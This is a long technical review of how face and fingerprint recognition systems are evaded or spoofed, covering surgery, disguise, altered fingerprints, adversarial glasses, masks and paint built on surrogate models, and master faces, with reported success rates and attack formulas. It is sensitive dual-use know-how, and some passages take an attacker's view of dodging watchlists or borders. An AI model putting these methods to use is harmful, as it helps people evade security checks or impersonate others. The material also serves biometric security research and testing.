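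The patients in these tests presumably wanted to look better, not to become unrecognisable. A surgeon who tried to make a face look different from an old photograph could probably do more, but nobody has measured how much. Ordinary cosmetic surgery still seems a poor way for someone on a watchlist to avoid recognition. It is expensive and painful, a good matcher recognises more than 99% of patients in good photos, and the benefit ends once the police have a photo of the new face.

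### Disguise, makeup and tattoos

Hats, sunglasses and makeup cost much less and can be taken off. Singh and colleagues tested them in a competition using 10,267 pairs of images. Each pair showed the same person, usually with a disguise or heavy makeup in at least one image. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, LightCNN failed to match 63.1% of the pairs, while the best competition entry failed to match 1.6%. Many of the wearers were not trying to hide their identity, including 100 brides photographed before and after their wedding makeup was applied. The published results did not report makeup separately.

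The strongest matchers tended to fail on the same images. Across the whole competition, the best entry missed roughly 690 genuine pairs at this FMR, and two other leading entries also missed 603 of them. An attacker whose disguise defeats one good matcher therefore has some reason to expect it to defeat another. Part of the overlap may occur only because some photos show very little of the face.

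Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems*, measured how recognition changes as tattoos or paint cover more of the face. They collected 500 pairs of photos of people with and without facial tattoos or face paint. When these covered less than a third of the face, ArcFace and a commercial system recognised everyone at a false match rate of 0.1%. When they covered more than two thirds, ArcFace could not produce a template from 20.4% of the images and rejected 13.2% of the rest, for a total failure rate of 30.9%. The commercial system's total was 19.8%.

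Even a face mostly covered in ink or paint is usually recognised. The consequences of failing to detect a face depend on where the camera is. A passport gate stays shut and a member of staff comes over, but a camera above a crowded hall may not record the person at all, which is the result someone avoiding recognition wants.

The ArcFace model in this test was trained on photos of celebrities, few of whom presumably have heavily tattooed or painted faces, so an attacker who knew the training distribution could have guessed that the model had this weakness. But a developer can reduce it. In *Face Beneath the Ink*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) added synthetic tattoos to ordinary photos and trained a network to remove them. They found that using the network to remove tattoos from real photos before comparison improved recognition.

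Makeup can also alter a face substantially, as Rathgeb, Dantcheva and Busch (2019) note in *Impact and Detection of Facial Beautification in Face Recognition*. Its effect on recognition depends on how much the face differs from the stored photo. Ibsen and colleagues cite an experiment in which matchers identified people better when both photos showed makeup than when only one did, so always wearing the same makeup does little to prevent recognition.

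Attackers who know the system can make cheap changes to their appearance more effective. Ibsen and colleagues mention the artist Adam Harvey's designs for hairstyles and makeup that stop one specific algorithm from finding a face. Computed patterns on glasses and other accessories use the same idea against the algorithm that matches faces.

### Why losing an identity is easier than acquiring a chosen one

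The same change to a face can be much more likely to help someone avoid recognition than to help them impersonate another person. The matcher compares faces as embeddings on a sphere, and accepts a face as a given person's if its embedding is within a certain angle of that person's template. Someone avoiding recognition can move out of their own small region in any direction, while an impersonator has to land inside another person's region.

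The FMR gives an idea of the difference. Imagine that a person could swap faces with a randomly chosen stranger. At an FMR of 0.1%, the swap would hide the person 99.9% of the time, but it would produce a match with one particular target only 0.1% of the time. Real alterations are much smaller than a swap, which is why even hiding often fails. But they still have to go in the right direction to produce a chosen match, and no surgeon can aim at a point in an embedding. (The same limits leave the victim of a copied face unable to replace it.)

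An impersonator who already looks like the target has an advantage. The competition's impersonation test contained 7,431 comparisons with people who resembled the target, deliberately or by chance, and 250 pairs of undisguised photos of the same person. When the threshold was set to accept only 0.01% of the lookalike comparisons, every matcher rejected at least 48.8% of the undisguised pairs.

That number is unreliable because 0.01% of 7,431 comparisons is less than one, so the threshold depends on the single most similar pair, and one mislabelled photo could move it a long way. At 0.1%, which allows about seven false matches, the best matcher still rejected 25.6% of the ordinary pairs. Lookalikes are clearly a problem for a matcher, but the organisers found them by searching the web and did not have to make one given person look like another.

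### Altered fingerprints

Damaging a fingertip is easier than reshaping a face, and fingerprint matchers depend on minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. *Altered Fingerprints* (Yoon, Feng and Jain, 2012) studied 4,433 altered prints of 270 people, obtained from a law enforcement agency. For 1,335 of these prints, an earlier print of the same finger was also available. A commercial matcher, with its threshold set to produce no false matches on a standard test collection, failed to link 83% of these altered prints to the earlier ones. Their match scores looked much like those of different fingers.

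These results differ greatly from those for plastic surgery, but the two are not directly comparable. The people in this collection had probably altered their fingers to hide their identity, and the threshold was stricter than in the face tests. The sample also includes only people whose alterations the authorities had noticed.

The remaining 17% still matched because enough of the original skin had survived. Police and border systems often take all ten fingers, and Yoon and colleagues note that five natural prints are generally enough to identify someone. A dodger therefore has to alter most of them, and on 85% of the agency's ten-finger cards more than five were altered. If each finger escaped a match independently with probability 0.83, all ten would escape only about 16% of the time:

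$$0.83^{10} \approx 0.16$$

The real share is probably higher, because the same person is likely to alter every finger in a similar way.

In 2009, police in Japan arrested a Chinese woman who had entered the country illegally after paying a surgeon to swap skin between the fingertips of her left and right hands. *Altered Fingerprints* (Tabassi, Chugh and colleagues, 2018), citing ABC News, reports that the border system had failed to identify her. Her ridges were still natural, but they were on the wrong fingers. Yoon and colleagues suggest comparing prints without regard to finger position in such cases. For ten fingers, this requires up to 100 comparisons per person instead of 10, which takes longer and gives more opportunities for a false match.

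Cases like hers seem to be rare. Tabassi and colleagues report that in 2014 the FBI identified 412 records in its database that indicated deliberate alteration. Yoon and colleagues had earlier put that database at 71 million records, which would make the rate about six in a million. The true rate must be higher, since fingerprint systems had detected almost none of the known cases. The rate also varies between groups. Yoon and colleagues cite reports that hundreds of asylum seekers had damaged their fingertips to avoid a match in the European Union's asylum database.

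All of these people wanted to avoid being recognized. Someone who wants to match another person's fingerprint typically uses a fake finger, which a liveness check may detect. The check has no fake to detect when an attacker presents an altered finger or their own bare face.

### The signs that alteration leaves

Altered fingers need a detector of their own, and Yoon and colleagues built one. Natural ridges flow smoothly except around a few points, such as the centre of a whorl, while scars often break the flow. The detector fits a smooth model to the ridge directions and measures the error at each place in the print:

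$$\varepsilon = \frac{\min\left(|\theta - \hat{\theta}|,\ \pi - |\theta - \hat{\theta}|\right)}{\pi/2}$$

Here θ is the measured ridge direction and θ̂ is the direction in the smooth model. The error is 0 where the two agree and 1 where they are at right angles. The detector also checks for unusual clusters of minutiae, which tend to appear along scars. A classifier trained on altered and natural prints combines both kinds of evidence.

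At a false alarm rate of 2.1%, Yoon and colleagues' detector caught 70.2% of altered prints, while NIST's standard software for judging fingerprint quality caught 31.6%. The quality software did poorly partly because many altered prints are clear, and it gave about 7% of altered prints its highest grade. Yoon and colleagues also flagged a person if at least six of their fingers looked altered. This rule caught 66.4% of people with more than five altered fingers and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the others.

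Even a 0.3% false alarm rate is high for a busy border. Among a million travellers, at the FBI's rate of six in a million, the detector would find about four people with altered prints and flag about 3,000 others. Gottschlich, Mikaelyan and colleagues point out in *Improving Fingerprint Alteration Detection* that false alarms mean more manual inspections, which cost money or slow the border down. Some flagged travellers will also have damaged prints for innocent reasons, since skin disease, manual work and a cancer drug can wear away or disrupt the ridges.

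The detector also did worse on images unlike those it was trained on. On 254 images from another government agency, with different formats and resolutions, it caught only 33.1% of altered prints at a 2.1% false alarm rate, less than half its earlier detection rate. Tabassi and colleagues later trained a deep network that caught 99.24% at a 2% false alarm rate. They used different images for training and testing but do not say whether the images came from different people, and one person supplied as many as 137 of the altered prints. The network may therefore have learned particular people's scars, and it could catch a much smaller share of altered prints from new people or in another agency's images.

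Alteration can also give people away without any software. The woman in Japan was under arrest for faking a marriage licence when the scars on her hands made the police suspicious. Border officials caught a drug dealer in 2005 because he limped from surgery connected with his altered prints. In another case, examiners reconstructed a man's damaged prints, searched the FBI's database with them, and identified him as a fugitive after two weeks.

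Facial surgery leaves signs too, and Singh, Agarwal and colleagues cite a detector that recognised it with almost 98% accuracy. An alarm based on this detector would be of little use at an airport, because nearly everyone it stopped would be an ordinary patient. Rathgeb and colleagues cite more than ten million reported cosmetic operations a year, about 40% of them on the face and head.

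## Measuring how well attacks built on a copy carry over

The surgery patients and most of the people in disguise in the previous section changed their faces without knowing anything about the matcher. An attacker with a surrogate model can instead compute a change that misleads the surrogate, then try it on the real system. To measure how much knowing the training data helps, a tester can build one surrogate with that knowledge and another without it, and compare how often their attacks succeed against the real system.

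### How an attacker computes a change

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model err. The attacker starts with a photo *x* and looks for an alteration δ, which is a set of changes to its pixels. In the notation of Tong and colleagues, somebody dodging an open-set matcher *S* solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ d\big(S(x + M\delta),\ S(x^{*})\big) \quad \text{with } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

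and an impersonator solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ d\big(S(x + M\delta),\ S(x_t^{*})\big) \quad \text{with } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here *x*\* is the stored photo of the dodger, *x*ₜ\* is the stored photo of the impersonator's target, and *d* is the distance between two embeddings (one minus their cosine similarity). *M* is a grid of ones and zeros that marks where the attacker may change the image, and ε limits the size of the change. Against a closed-set classifier, the dodger maximises the loss for their own name, and the impersonator minimises the loss for the target's name.

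An attacker with the target model's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the distance, adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that helps, and repeat. An attacker without those weights does the same calculation on a surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines *transfer* strictly, meaning that the attacker sends no queries to the target while preparing the attack.

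The same formulas describe two different attackers. One bypasses the camera by injecting an image into the system and can change every pixel by an amount too small to notice, so *M* is all ones and ε is small. The other wears glasses or a mask, so *M* covers only that item, but ε can be large. The wearer's pattern also has to survive printing, lighting and the camera.

### Why separate matchers make some of the same mistakes

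Good matchers arrange faces in much the same way. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) describes an attack that relies on this regularity, which the attack's designers had checked on several open-source matchers. Write *x*ᵢ and *y* for the surrogate's embeddings of two faces. The score that the target gives the same two faces is then

$$s_i = \langle x_i, y \rangle + \eta_i$$

where the first term is the surrogate's own score and η_i is the mismatch between the two models. If the mismatch is small, two faces that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

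Training probably explains much of this. Many matchers learn from overlapping datasets with similar loss functions, so they are likely to crowd together the same rare kinds of face.

Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, found that impersonations transfer more often when attackers compute the change to the image using the surrogate's embedding instead of its list of names. They trained four matchers on four public collections and tested impersonations built on each matcher against the others. The average success rate was 28% using the embedding and 11% using the list of names. The lists of names differ between collections, but Zhong and Deng suggest that the embedding spaces have more in common.

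Experiments on photographs of objects and animals give some evidence that similar training data helps attacks transfer. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer…?*, point out that most transfer tests train the surrogate and the target on the same collection, which has probably made transfer look easier than it is. They divided a large collection so that the two models shared neither images nor categories. To get the target to label a photo as a snake, for example, they altered the photo until the surrogate's internal features resembled those of a lizard. When the two models had related categories, such as different breeds of dog, the target gave the intended label 33% of the time, averaged over 11 pairs of categories, compared with 21% over 10 pairs when the categories had less in common. Inkawhich and colleagues had used a few queries to the target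 to pick the most promising pairs.

So a surrogate can be useful without training on any of the target's images, though training on images of similar things helps. Any two collections of faces are probably more alike than those halves were, so an attacker may gain less from matching the target's collection exactly.

Shared geometry only partly explains whether an attack carries over. Two matchers may give similar results on ordinary faces but respond differently to a computed pattern that no ordinary face contains. The calculation uses whatever works on the surrogate, including quirks of its particular weights that the target may not share.

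### From printed glasses to painted faces

Wearable attacks on face recognition date back to *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), in which Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed computed patterns on the frames of glasses. Wei, Yu and Zhao write in *Face De-Identification* (2026) that later work on both dodging and impersonation followed this approach. Zhong and Deng classify it as an attack that assumes full access to the target model, so it did not show that glasses designed against one model would fool another. Researchers have since tried hats, stickers, makeup, fabric masks, projected light and 3D-printed coverings, some of which also fool liveness checks. Wei and colleagues note that these attacks still have no standard benchmark, which makes success rates hard to compare.

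*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a grey pattern worn on the forehead. The researchers computed it from about 10,000 ArcFace similarity scores, without looking at the model's weights. At ten comparisons a second, a default limit they cite for one cloud service, collecting that many scores takes about 17 minutes. Ten people then wore the printed pattern while walking towards a camera. ArcFace picked the wrong person in 63–72% of video frames. FaceNet, which was not used to design the pattern, did so in 92–99%.

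The attack unexpectedly worked better on a model it was not designed for, and a comparison on stored photos suggests why. The table shows how often each covering lowered a genuine pair's score below the match threshold.

| Covering on the forehead | ArcFace (used in the design) | FaceNet (unseen) | SphereFace (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Piece of a stranger's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
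| Computed pattern | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

FaceNet was easy to defeat with a piece of somebody else's forehead, which requires no surrogate. Compared with that baseline, the computed pattern added 18 percentage points on FaceNet and 75 on ArcFace. The attack did transfer, but the headline figure for FaceNet is mostly due to a weak matcher. ArcFace still identified the right person in about a third of the video frames, and a watchlist camera that checks every frame may need only one correct match.

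Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial camera without inside information about it. They computed patterns using three downloadable matchers and displayed the patterns on a phone held near the mouth. The camera failed to identify the user in 48–56% of trials, compared with 24–28% for three earlier designs displayed the same way. A blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition. The percentages are rough because only five volunteers took part. Staff at a gate would also ask anyone holding a phone in front of their face to put it away.

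The largest of these recent tests used face paint. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, computed patterns of stripes and chevrons, painted them on 20 people and took 1,120 photos, counting those of the unpainted faces. Ten matchers correctly matched 99.5% of pairs without paint, 95% with a random pattern and 80% with the best computed one. When the researchers had used an image generator to simulate the same pattern on photographs, accuracy had fallen to 26%. Most of the predicted effect disappeared on real skin under good lighting. (Several participants said they could not unlock their phones, perhaps because phones use stricter thresholds.)

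### What FACESEC found about each kind of knowledge

Unlike these tests, *FACESEC* by Tong and colleagues varied what the attacker knew about training, and it remains the most direct test. The team built five closed-set systems to identify the person in a photo from a list of 100 people. Each system used a different architecture: VGGFace, FaceNet or one of three versions of ArcFace with different numbers of layers. The team trained each system on 150 photos of each person and tested it on one more photo of each, so every success rate is based on 100 faces.

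The attacker knew the target model's exact training set, its architecture, both, or neither. An attacker who did not know the architecture computed the attack on the four architectures other than the target's together, on the assumption that a change that misleads several models is more likely to mislead another. When the attacker knew both, the test used the target model itself.

Tong and colleagues tried four ways of changing the image. One made small changes to every pixel, using the standard method of projected gradient descent (PGD). The other three changed only the area covered by glasses, by stickers on the cheeks and forehead, or by a face mask with a coarse grid of colours. The table shows the dodging results, averaged over the five systems.

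| Change to the image | No knowledge | Training set | Architecture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, slightly (PGD) | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Glasses | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Face mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |
| Average of the three wearables | 14% | 17% | 54% | 99% |

Knowing the exact training set raised the success rate of an attacker wearing one of these items by about three percentage points, while knowing the architecture raised it by about 40. The gain from the training set was fairly consistent, as the success rate rose in 10 of the 15 combinations of system and wearable and fell in none. Most of that gain came from the face mask.

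Impersonation with the same wearables almost never transferred. The average success rate was 0.5% with no knowledge, 0.5% with the training set, 7% with the architecture and 81% with both. Knowing the training set alone gave impersonators no measurable advantage. FaceNet accounted for three quarters of the total from which the 7% was averaged.

Tong and colleagues also computed single designs for groups of people. With full access to the closed-set systems, a mask design shared by 20 people still succeeded 56–91% of the time, while stickers shared by 20 people failed completely on all three ArcFace systems. A group can therefore share some designs, at least when it has the weights. (The paper also tests a defence that protected some of the systems from glasses but left most of them open to masks.)

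All these wearables existed only as changes to stored images. The face-paint results suggest that printing and photographing them would lower the success rates considerably. Because the success rate is one minus the system's accuracy, it also includes any failures that ordinary glasses or a plain mask would have caused.

### How much of the difference comes from shared weights

The attacker in the no-knowledge column still had other photographs of the same 100 people, from the same public collection. The three-point difference therefore measures how much the exact training photographs help an attacker who already has the right people and the right distribution. The closed-set test doesn't measure how much the distribution itself helps, because every attacker had photographs from it.

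A different problem with the architecture column is that an attacker who "knew the architecture" probably also had the target's starting weights. Tong and colleagues describe starting each closed-set model, presumably including the surrogates, from the public model with the same architecture.

Their tests on open-set matchers help to separate the two. These used models whose developers had trained them separately, including two FaceNets with the same architecture and different training sets. The three ArcFace models shared a training set and a loss but had different numbers of layers. Tong and colleagues computed each attack on one model and tried it on all the others, which gives these average dodging rates:

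| Target | Surrogate | Wearables | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | Same architecture, different training set | 37% | 71% |
| FaceNet | Different architecture and training set | 25% | 24% |
| ArcFace | Same training set and loss, different number of layers | 34% | 53% |
| ArcFace | Different training set, loss and architecture | 32% | 37% |

Sharing an architecture raised the success rate of wearables by 12 points when the models had been trained separately, far less than the 40 points in the closed-set test. The contrast is clearest with stickers. Knowing the architecture raised their success against the closed-set FaceNet from 1% to 92%. Stickers built on a surrogate with the same architecture but its own weights succeeded 15% of the time against the corresponding open-set FaceNet, compared with about 12% for unrelated surrogates. The two tests differ in other ways, such as the use of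 several surrogates at once, but shared starting weights are the most plausible explanation for most of the gap.

Using the same training set added only two points for wearables, even though the ArcFace models also had the same loss and a similar design. The advantage was 15 points for PGD, so the training set may matter more to an attacker who can inject images.

Wearable impersonation almost always failed here too, succeeding 2% of the time on average across all 90 combinations of surrogate, target and wearable, and no more than 12% for any one combination. Dodging succeeded 36% of the time on average. Even a small mismatch between the surrogate and the target can make an impersonator miss the one small region that counts as a match.

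For the owner of an airport gate, the supplier's choice of starting weights probably matters more than whether the list of training photos is secret. If the supplier adapted a public model, an attacker who downloads that model may get much of the advantage reported in FACESEC's architecture column. The attacker would get less of it if the supplier had trained the same published design from scratch.

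### Tests that change one ingredient at a time

Zhong and Deng varied the training set, the loss and the architecture separately. For each, they trained four matchers that differed only in that respect and tested attacks built on each one against the other three. They used 10,000 pairs of photos of different people and changed one photo in each pair almost invisibly, so that the matcher would accept it as the other person. The table gives the average success rate on the unseen matcher at an FMR of 0.1%.

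| What differs between surrogate and target | Basic method | Improved method | Improved method with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 28% | 79% | 88% |
| Loss | 24% | 86% | 91% |
| Architecture | 19% | 82% | 89% |

With the basic method, a different architecture weakened the attack most, which agrees with FACESEC. With the better methods, the three rows are nearly equal. The improved method varies the image slightly at each step of the calculation, and dropout randomly switches off parts of the surrogate. Both make the attack less likely to rely on one model's quirks. A skilled attacker may therefore need less knowledge of the target than results from weak attacks suggest.

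Using several surrogates seems to help much less with wearables. When Tong and colleagues went from the best single surrogate to four surrogates and a more stable calculation, PGD's average success rate rose from 32% to 79%. The rate for glasses rose only from 7% to 13%, and for stickers from 0.4% to 3%.

The surrogate's training data also affected transfer in Zhong and Deng's test. With the basic method, attacks computed on a matcher trained on CASIA-WebFace, which has about half a million photos, transferred 8% of the time. The rate was 51% for a matcher trained on VGGFace2, which has 3.3 million photos with more variety in pose and age. An attacker may gain more from a large and varied collection than from one that resembles the target's, but the test included no surrogate trained on the target's own data for comparison.

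The same approach also worked against commercial systems. Surrogates trained only on CASIA-WebFace produced images that a commercial face service accepted 80.5% of the time at a false match rate of 0.1%, and 51.9% of the time at 0.001%. Attackers could do this without knowing the service's training data, but they had to control every pixel of the image, which a traveller in front of a camera can't do.

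The face-paint experiment also tests whether an attack carries over better when the copy and the target share training data. Borsukiewicz and colleagues computed their most effective pattern on TransFace, a matcher trained on the Glint360K collection. Three of the other matchers shared one architecture, IResNet50, but were trained on different collections, one of them Glint360K. Compared with random paint, the computed pattern lowered accuracy by 16 points on the matcher trained on Glint360K and by 12 and 22 points on the other two, so sharing the data gave no clear advantage.

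Differences between targets were much larger. On the painted faces, the two FaceNets matched about half of the pairs, while several stronger matchers still matched about 95%. Even TransFace itself matched 91%. Replacing an old matcher with a good current one may therefore protect better against this attack than keeping the old matcher's training data secret.

### Subtracting failures that need no surrogate

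A transfer rate can also be misleading because matchers sometimes match two different people without any attack. *Adv-TGD* (2026) tests an impersonation method on pairs of different people. Before the attack, 4.3% of the pairs counted as successes on average, and 13.6% did on one matcher. Subtracting these cases gives a better measure of what the attack adds.

The problem is larger in a competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) computed attacks on one public ArcFace model and tried them on matchers that the competing teams had built to resist such attacks. They also tested two kinds of image damage that require no surrogate: a grid of black lines across the face, and corruption of the most significant bits of the pixel values. The table averages the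 three best entries and leaves out a fourth, whose equal error rate (the error at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal) was 39% even on clean images.

| Change to the image | Surrogate needed | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pixel values | No | 94% | Not tested |
| Grid of black lines | No | 72% | Not tested |
| Computed noise in patches (PI-FGSM) | Yes | 33% | 16% |
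| Computed noise that allows for changes of scale (SI-FGSM) | Yes | 19% | 9% |

Crude damage beat both computed attacks by a wide margin, but it is much easier to see, and a quality check might reject the damaged images before they reach the matcher. Still, these results give an attacker who only wants to avoid a match little reason to build a surrogate. A surrogate is more useful for impersonation, because random damage is very unlikely to make one face match another.

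Even the low impersonation rates include errors that the matchers make without an attack. The winning matcher accepted 6.1% of the SI-FGSM impersonations, and its equal error rate on clean images was 4.1%. PI-FGSM, one of the test attacks, was also among the ten attacks in the training material, so the teams could prepare for it, although the competition's designers describe the test attacks as unseen.

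In a separate part of the competition, entrants submitted software to detect altered images. The winning entry missed 0.19% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean photos. The black grid was generally the hardest to detect, probably because the detectors' training examples included nothing like it.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

Nobody in this group of studies has varied the distribution, the exact training data, the starting weights and the architecture separately. A tester could do it with one target and nine kinds of surrogate. The surrogate's training data would come from another distribution, from the target's distribution but with different people, or from the exact training set. For each of these, the surrogate would have a different architecture, the same architecture with its own starting weights, or the same architecture with the target's starting weights.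 (Models with different architectures can't share all their weights, so there is no fourth option.)

| Effect to measure | Compare two surrogates that differ only in this |
|---|---|
| Distribution | Data from another population, or from the target's population with no person in common |
| Exact training data | Different people from the same population, or the target's own training set |
| Architecture | A different design or the same one, each with its own starting weights |
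| Starting weights | The same design with separate starting weights, or with the target's |

If the target began as a public pretrained model, the surrogate with separate starting weights should begin from a second model trained from scratch on the same data as the public one. Otherwise the pretraining data would differ as well as the weights. For a closed-set system, the tester should add a surrogate trained on other photos of the same people, as FACESEC did, because a company insider could easily collect such photos.

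The tester should use the same attack method and the same amount of computing for every surrogate. FACESEC compared four surrogates with one, which mixes the value of knowledge with that of having several models. The tester should also train each kind of surrogate several times, since a single lucky run could easily look like an effect of a few points, and should fix the target's threshold in advance at a stated FMR.

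Each result needs two baselines: the success rate with no alteration, and the success rate with a version of the same item that was not computed to fool the system, such as plain glasses or random paint. Dodging and impersonation need separate results because knowledge that helps with one may be useless for the other.

The test also needs enough faces to detect a small difference. Suppose the true success rates are 14% without the training set and 17% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 2,300 faces in each condition, or fewer if both conditions use the same faces. FACESEC used 100 faces. The tester can run this comparison on stored images, then have people wear the best few designs in front of the real camera with the gate's liveness check switched on.

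## Finding faces that match too many people

In the tests described above, impersonation with glasses, stickers or masks almost never transferred, because the attacker had to land in the small region of the sphere around one chosen person. Matching any one of the enrolled people is easier, because the attacker can aim for a place where many people's regions overlap. Uneven training can create such places, because a network tends to put faces close together when they belong to groups it has seen least, such as children.

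In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) looked for these crowded places with a computer search for the face with the highest average score against everyone in a collection. The face it found depended on the matcher's training set. The search produced faces of old men for matchers trained on CASIA-WebFace and faces of boys for one trained on MS-Celeb-1M. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, suggests that boys appear because MS-Celeb-1M has few photographs of children, since most celebrities are teenagers or adults.

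One of the searches that produced a boy's face used a collection with no children in it, so the crowding of faces probably came from the matcher rather than the people in the collection. The boy's face matched 5.7% and 7.3% of the people in two parts of another collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), where ordinary strangers matched 0.3–0.5% of the time.

Which faces match the most people also depends on who is enrolled. All eight faces from the main searches were male, and men made up more than three quarters of the collections searched. When the team searched among women only, the resulting faces were female. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing both the matcher's training distribution and roughly who is enrolled.

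### Wolves and partial fingerprints

Some people naturally match too many others. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) summarises a scheme from 1998 speaker recognition research that sorts people into four types named after animals. Sheep match themselves well and others poorly, goats are hard to recognise, lambs are easy to impersonate, and wolves are good at impersonating lambs. A face matcher that compares embeddings by angle gives two faces the same score in either order, so a person whose face matches many others is both a wolf and a lamb.

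Let *p*(*x*) be the share of other people whom a sample *x* matches. The FMR is the average of *p*(*x*) over ordinary samples. The wolf attack probability, a measure that Nguyen and colleagues take from earlier work on fingerprints and finger veins, is the highest value that any sample reaches:

$$\text{FMR} = \operatorname{average}_x\, p(x), \qquad \text{WAP} = \max_x\, p(x)$$

The maximum could be much higher than the average of 0.1%. A criminal group with several members and one borrowed passport would want to send the member with the highest *p*(*x*) or, better still, the one who most resembles the passport's holder.

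Fingerprint readers on phones made the maximum easier to raise. Their sensors are small, so the phone compares fragments of a print, and a fragment has fewer minutiae to tell one finger from another. Phones also store several fragments, each of which gives a stranger another chance. Suppose a phone holds 12 fragments of each of two fingers, and the FMR for one comparison is 0.1%. If the comparisons are independent, one touch by a stranger succeeds with probability

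$$1 - 0.999^{24} \approx 2.4\%$$

and five touches with different fingers succeed about 11% of the time. MasterPrints improve on those odds. They are partial prints chosen or constructed to resemble fragments from as many people as possible. The first artificial ones were only sets of minutiae, and a later project used a neural network to produce actual images.

### Searching for a master face

A face camera normally sees the whole face, so the weakness of small sensors doesn't apply. It was therefore a surprise when Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, reported that a single synthetic face could match more than 20% of a population. They define a master face as the image that matches the most people in a collection *D*:

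$$x_{\text{mf}} = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{v \in D} f\big(M(x), M(v), \theta\big)$$

Here *M* turns an image into an embedding, θ is the threshold, and *f* is 1 if the two embeddings match and 0 if they don't. Dividing the sum by the number of people in *D* gives the coverage. Because *f* jumps from 0 to 1, a tiny change to the image usually leaves the sum unchanged, so the step-by-step calculation used for adversarial examples can't find which changes would increase it. The search instead imitates evolution. An image generator produces a batch of faces, the computer keeps those with the highest coverage, and the generator makes variations of them for the next batch.

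Shmelkin and colleagues ran the search on 4,038 people from LFW and tested the result on 1,711 others. They also used the whole collection to search for nine faces that together matched as many people as possible.

| Matcher | Best randomly generated face | Master face | Nine master faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dlib | 4.7% | 21.6% | 63.9% |
| FaceNet | 9.9% | 16.6% | 43.8% |
| SphereFace | 6.8% | 17.6% | 44.2% |

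The last column is less reliable than the others because the nine faces were scored on the same people they were built to match. The headline figure of over 20% also needs a caveat, since FaceNet and SphereFace used thresholds set for an FMR of about 0.1%, while Dlib used its maker's recommended threshold, which may be looser. Nine well-placed points in Dlib's embedding space covered 92% of the collection.

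The first column is perhaps the most worrying. Simply generating thousands of faces at random and keeping the best one was enough to match about a tenth of the test population on FaceNet. Strong wolves, faces that match many people, were evidently common in that matcher, although its average false match rate (FMR) looked respectable.

A test that only compares real people with each other can miss a face that matches too many of them. Terhörst and colleagues object that if many people crowd together at one point, they should already match one another, and an ordinary test would detect this. But most of the people whom the FaceNet master face matched probably don't match one another. If the 16.6% of people it matched all matched each other, those pairs alone would make up about 0.166², or 2.8%, of all pairs, which is 28 times the measured FMR. Most of these people must instead lie around the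 master face in different directions. With a threshold of 70 degrees, for example, two people can each match a face between them while being as much as 140 degrees apart.

### The same faces on newer matchers

Terhörst and colleagues tested the published master faces from both research groups on six newer matchers, including ArcFace, MagFace and two versions of ElasticFace. They used three collections with more than 50,000 images in all. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the master faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average. Their scores looked like those of ordinary impostors.

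Even 0.31% is less impressive than it sounds, because a person counts as matched if any of their photos matches. The collection used has about 13 photos per person, so an ordinary stranger's face would also have several chances to match each person.

However, the matchers in this experiment were both newer than the ones the faces had been built for and different from them. The faces did no better on LFW than elsewhere, even though both groups had used much of LFW in their searches, which suggests that the change of matcher mattered more than the change of population. The results show that these faces don't transfer, but they leave open whether a newer matcher has master faces of its own.

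In *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022) searched for master faces directly on MagFace and ElasticFace. Nine faces covered 6–9% of LFW at a false match rate of about 0.1%. That is far below the 44–64% for the older matchers, but the faces of nine unrelated strangers would cover at most about 0.9%.

The team scored those faces, too, on the people used in the search, but also tested them on 1,559 people who weren't used in it, sampled to reflect the world's mix of ethnic groups. Nine faces together matched about 15% of these people on MagFace and 6–7% on ElasticFace, at thresholds where the faces of nine random people would match roughly 3–4%. The advantage was about fourfold on MagFace and a little over twofold on ElasticFace. Both matchers had trained on a version of MS-Celeb-1M, which was also the source of the test photos, so some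 of the people tested may have been in the training set. Dai and colleagues found that matchers separate people in their training data better than others, so the advantage could be larger among people outside it.

### The capacity argument

Terhörst and colleagues also make a theoretical case that master faces will become less of a threat. Imagine a matcher with perfect separation, in which every person is a single point on the sphere and every two people are farther apart than the match distance *r*. The capacity *N* is the largest number of people who fit on the sphere under this rule. The maximum coverage *N̄* is the largest number who can all lie within *r* of one master face while still staying more than *r* apart from each other. The best possible master face then matches a share

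$$\eta(r, d) = \frac{\bar{N}(r, d)}{N(r, d)}$$

of everyone the sphere can hold, where *d* is the number of dimensions.

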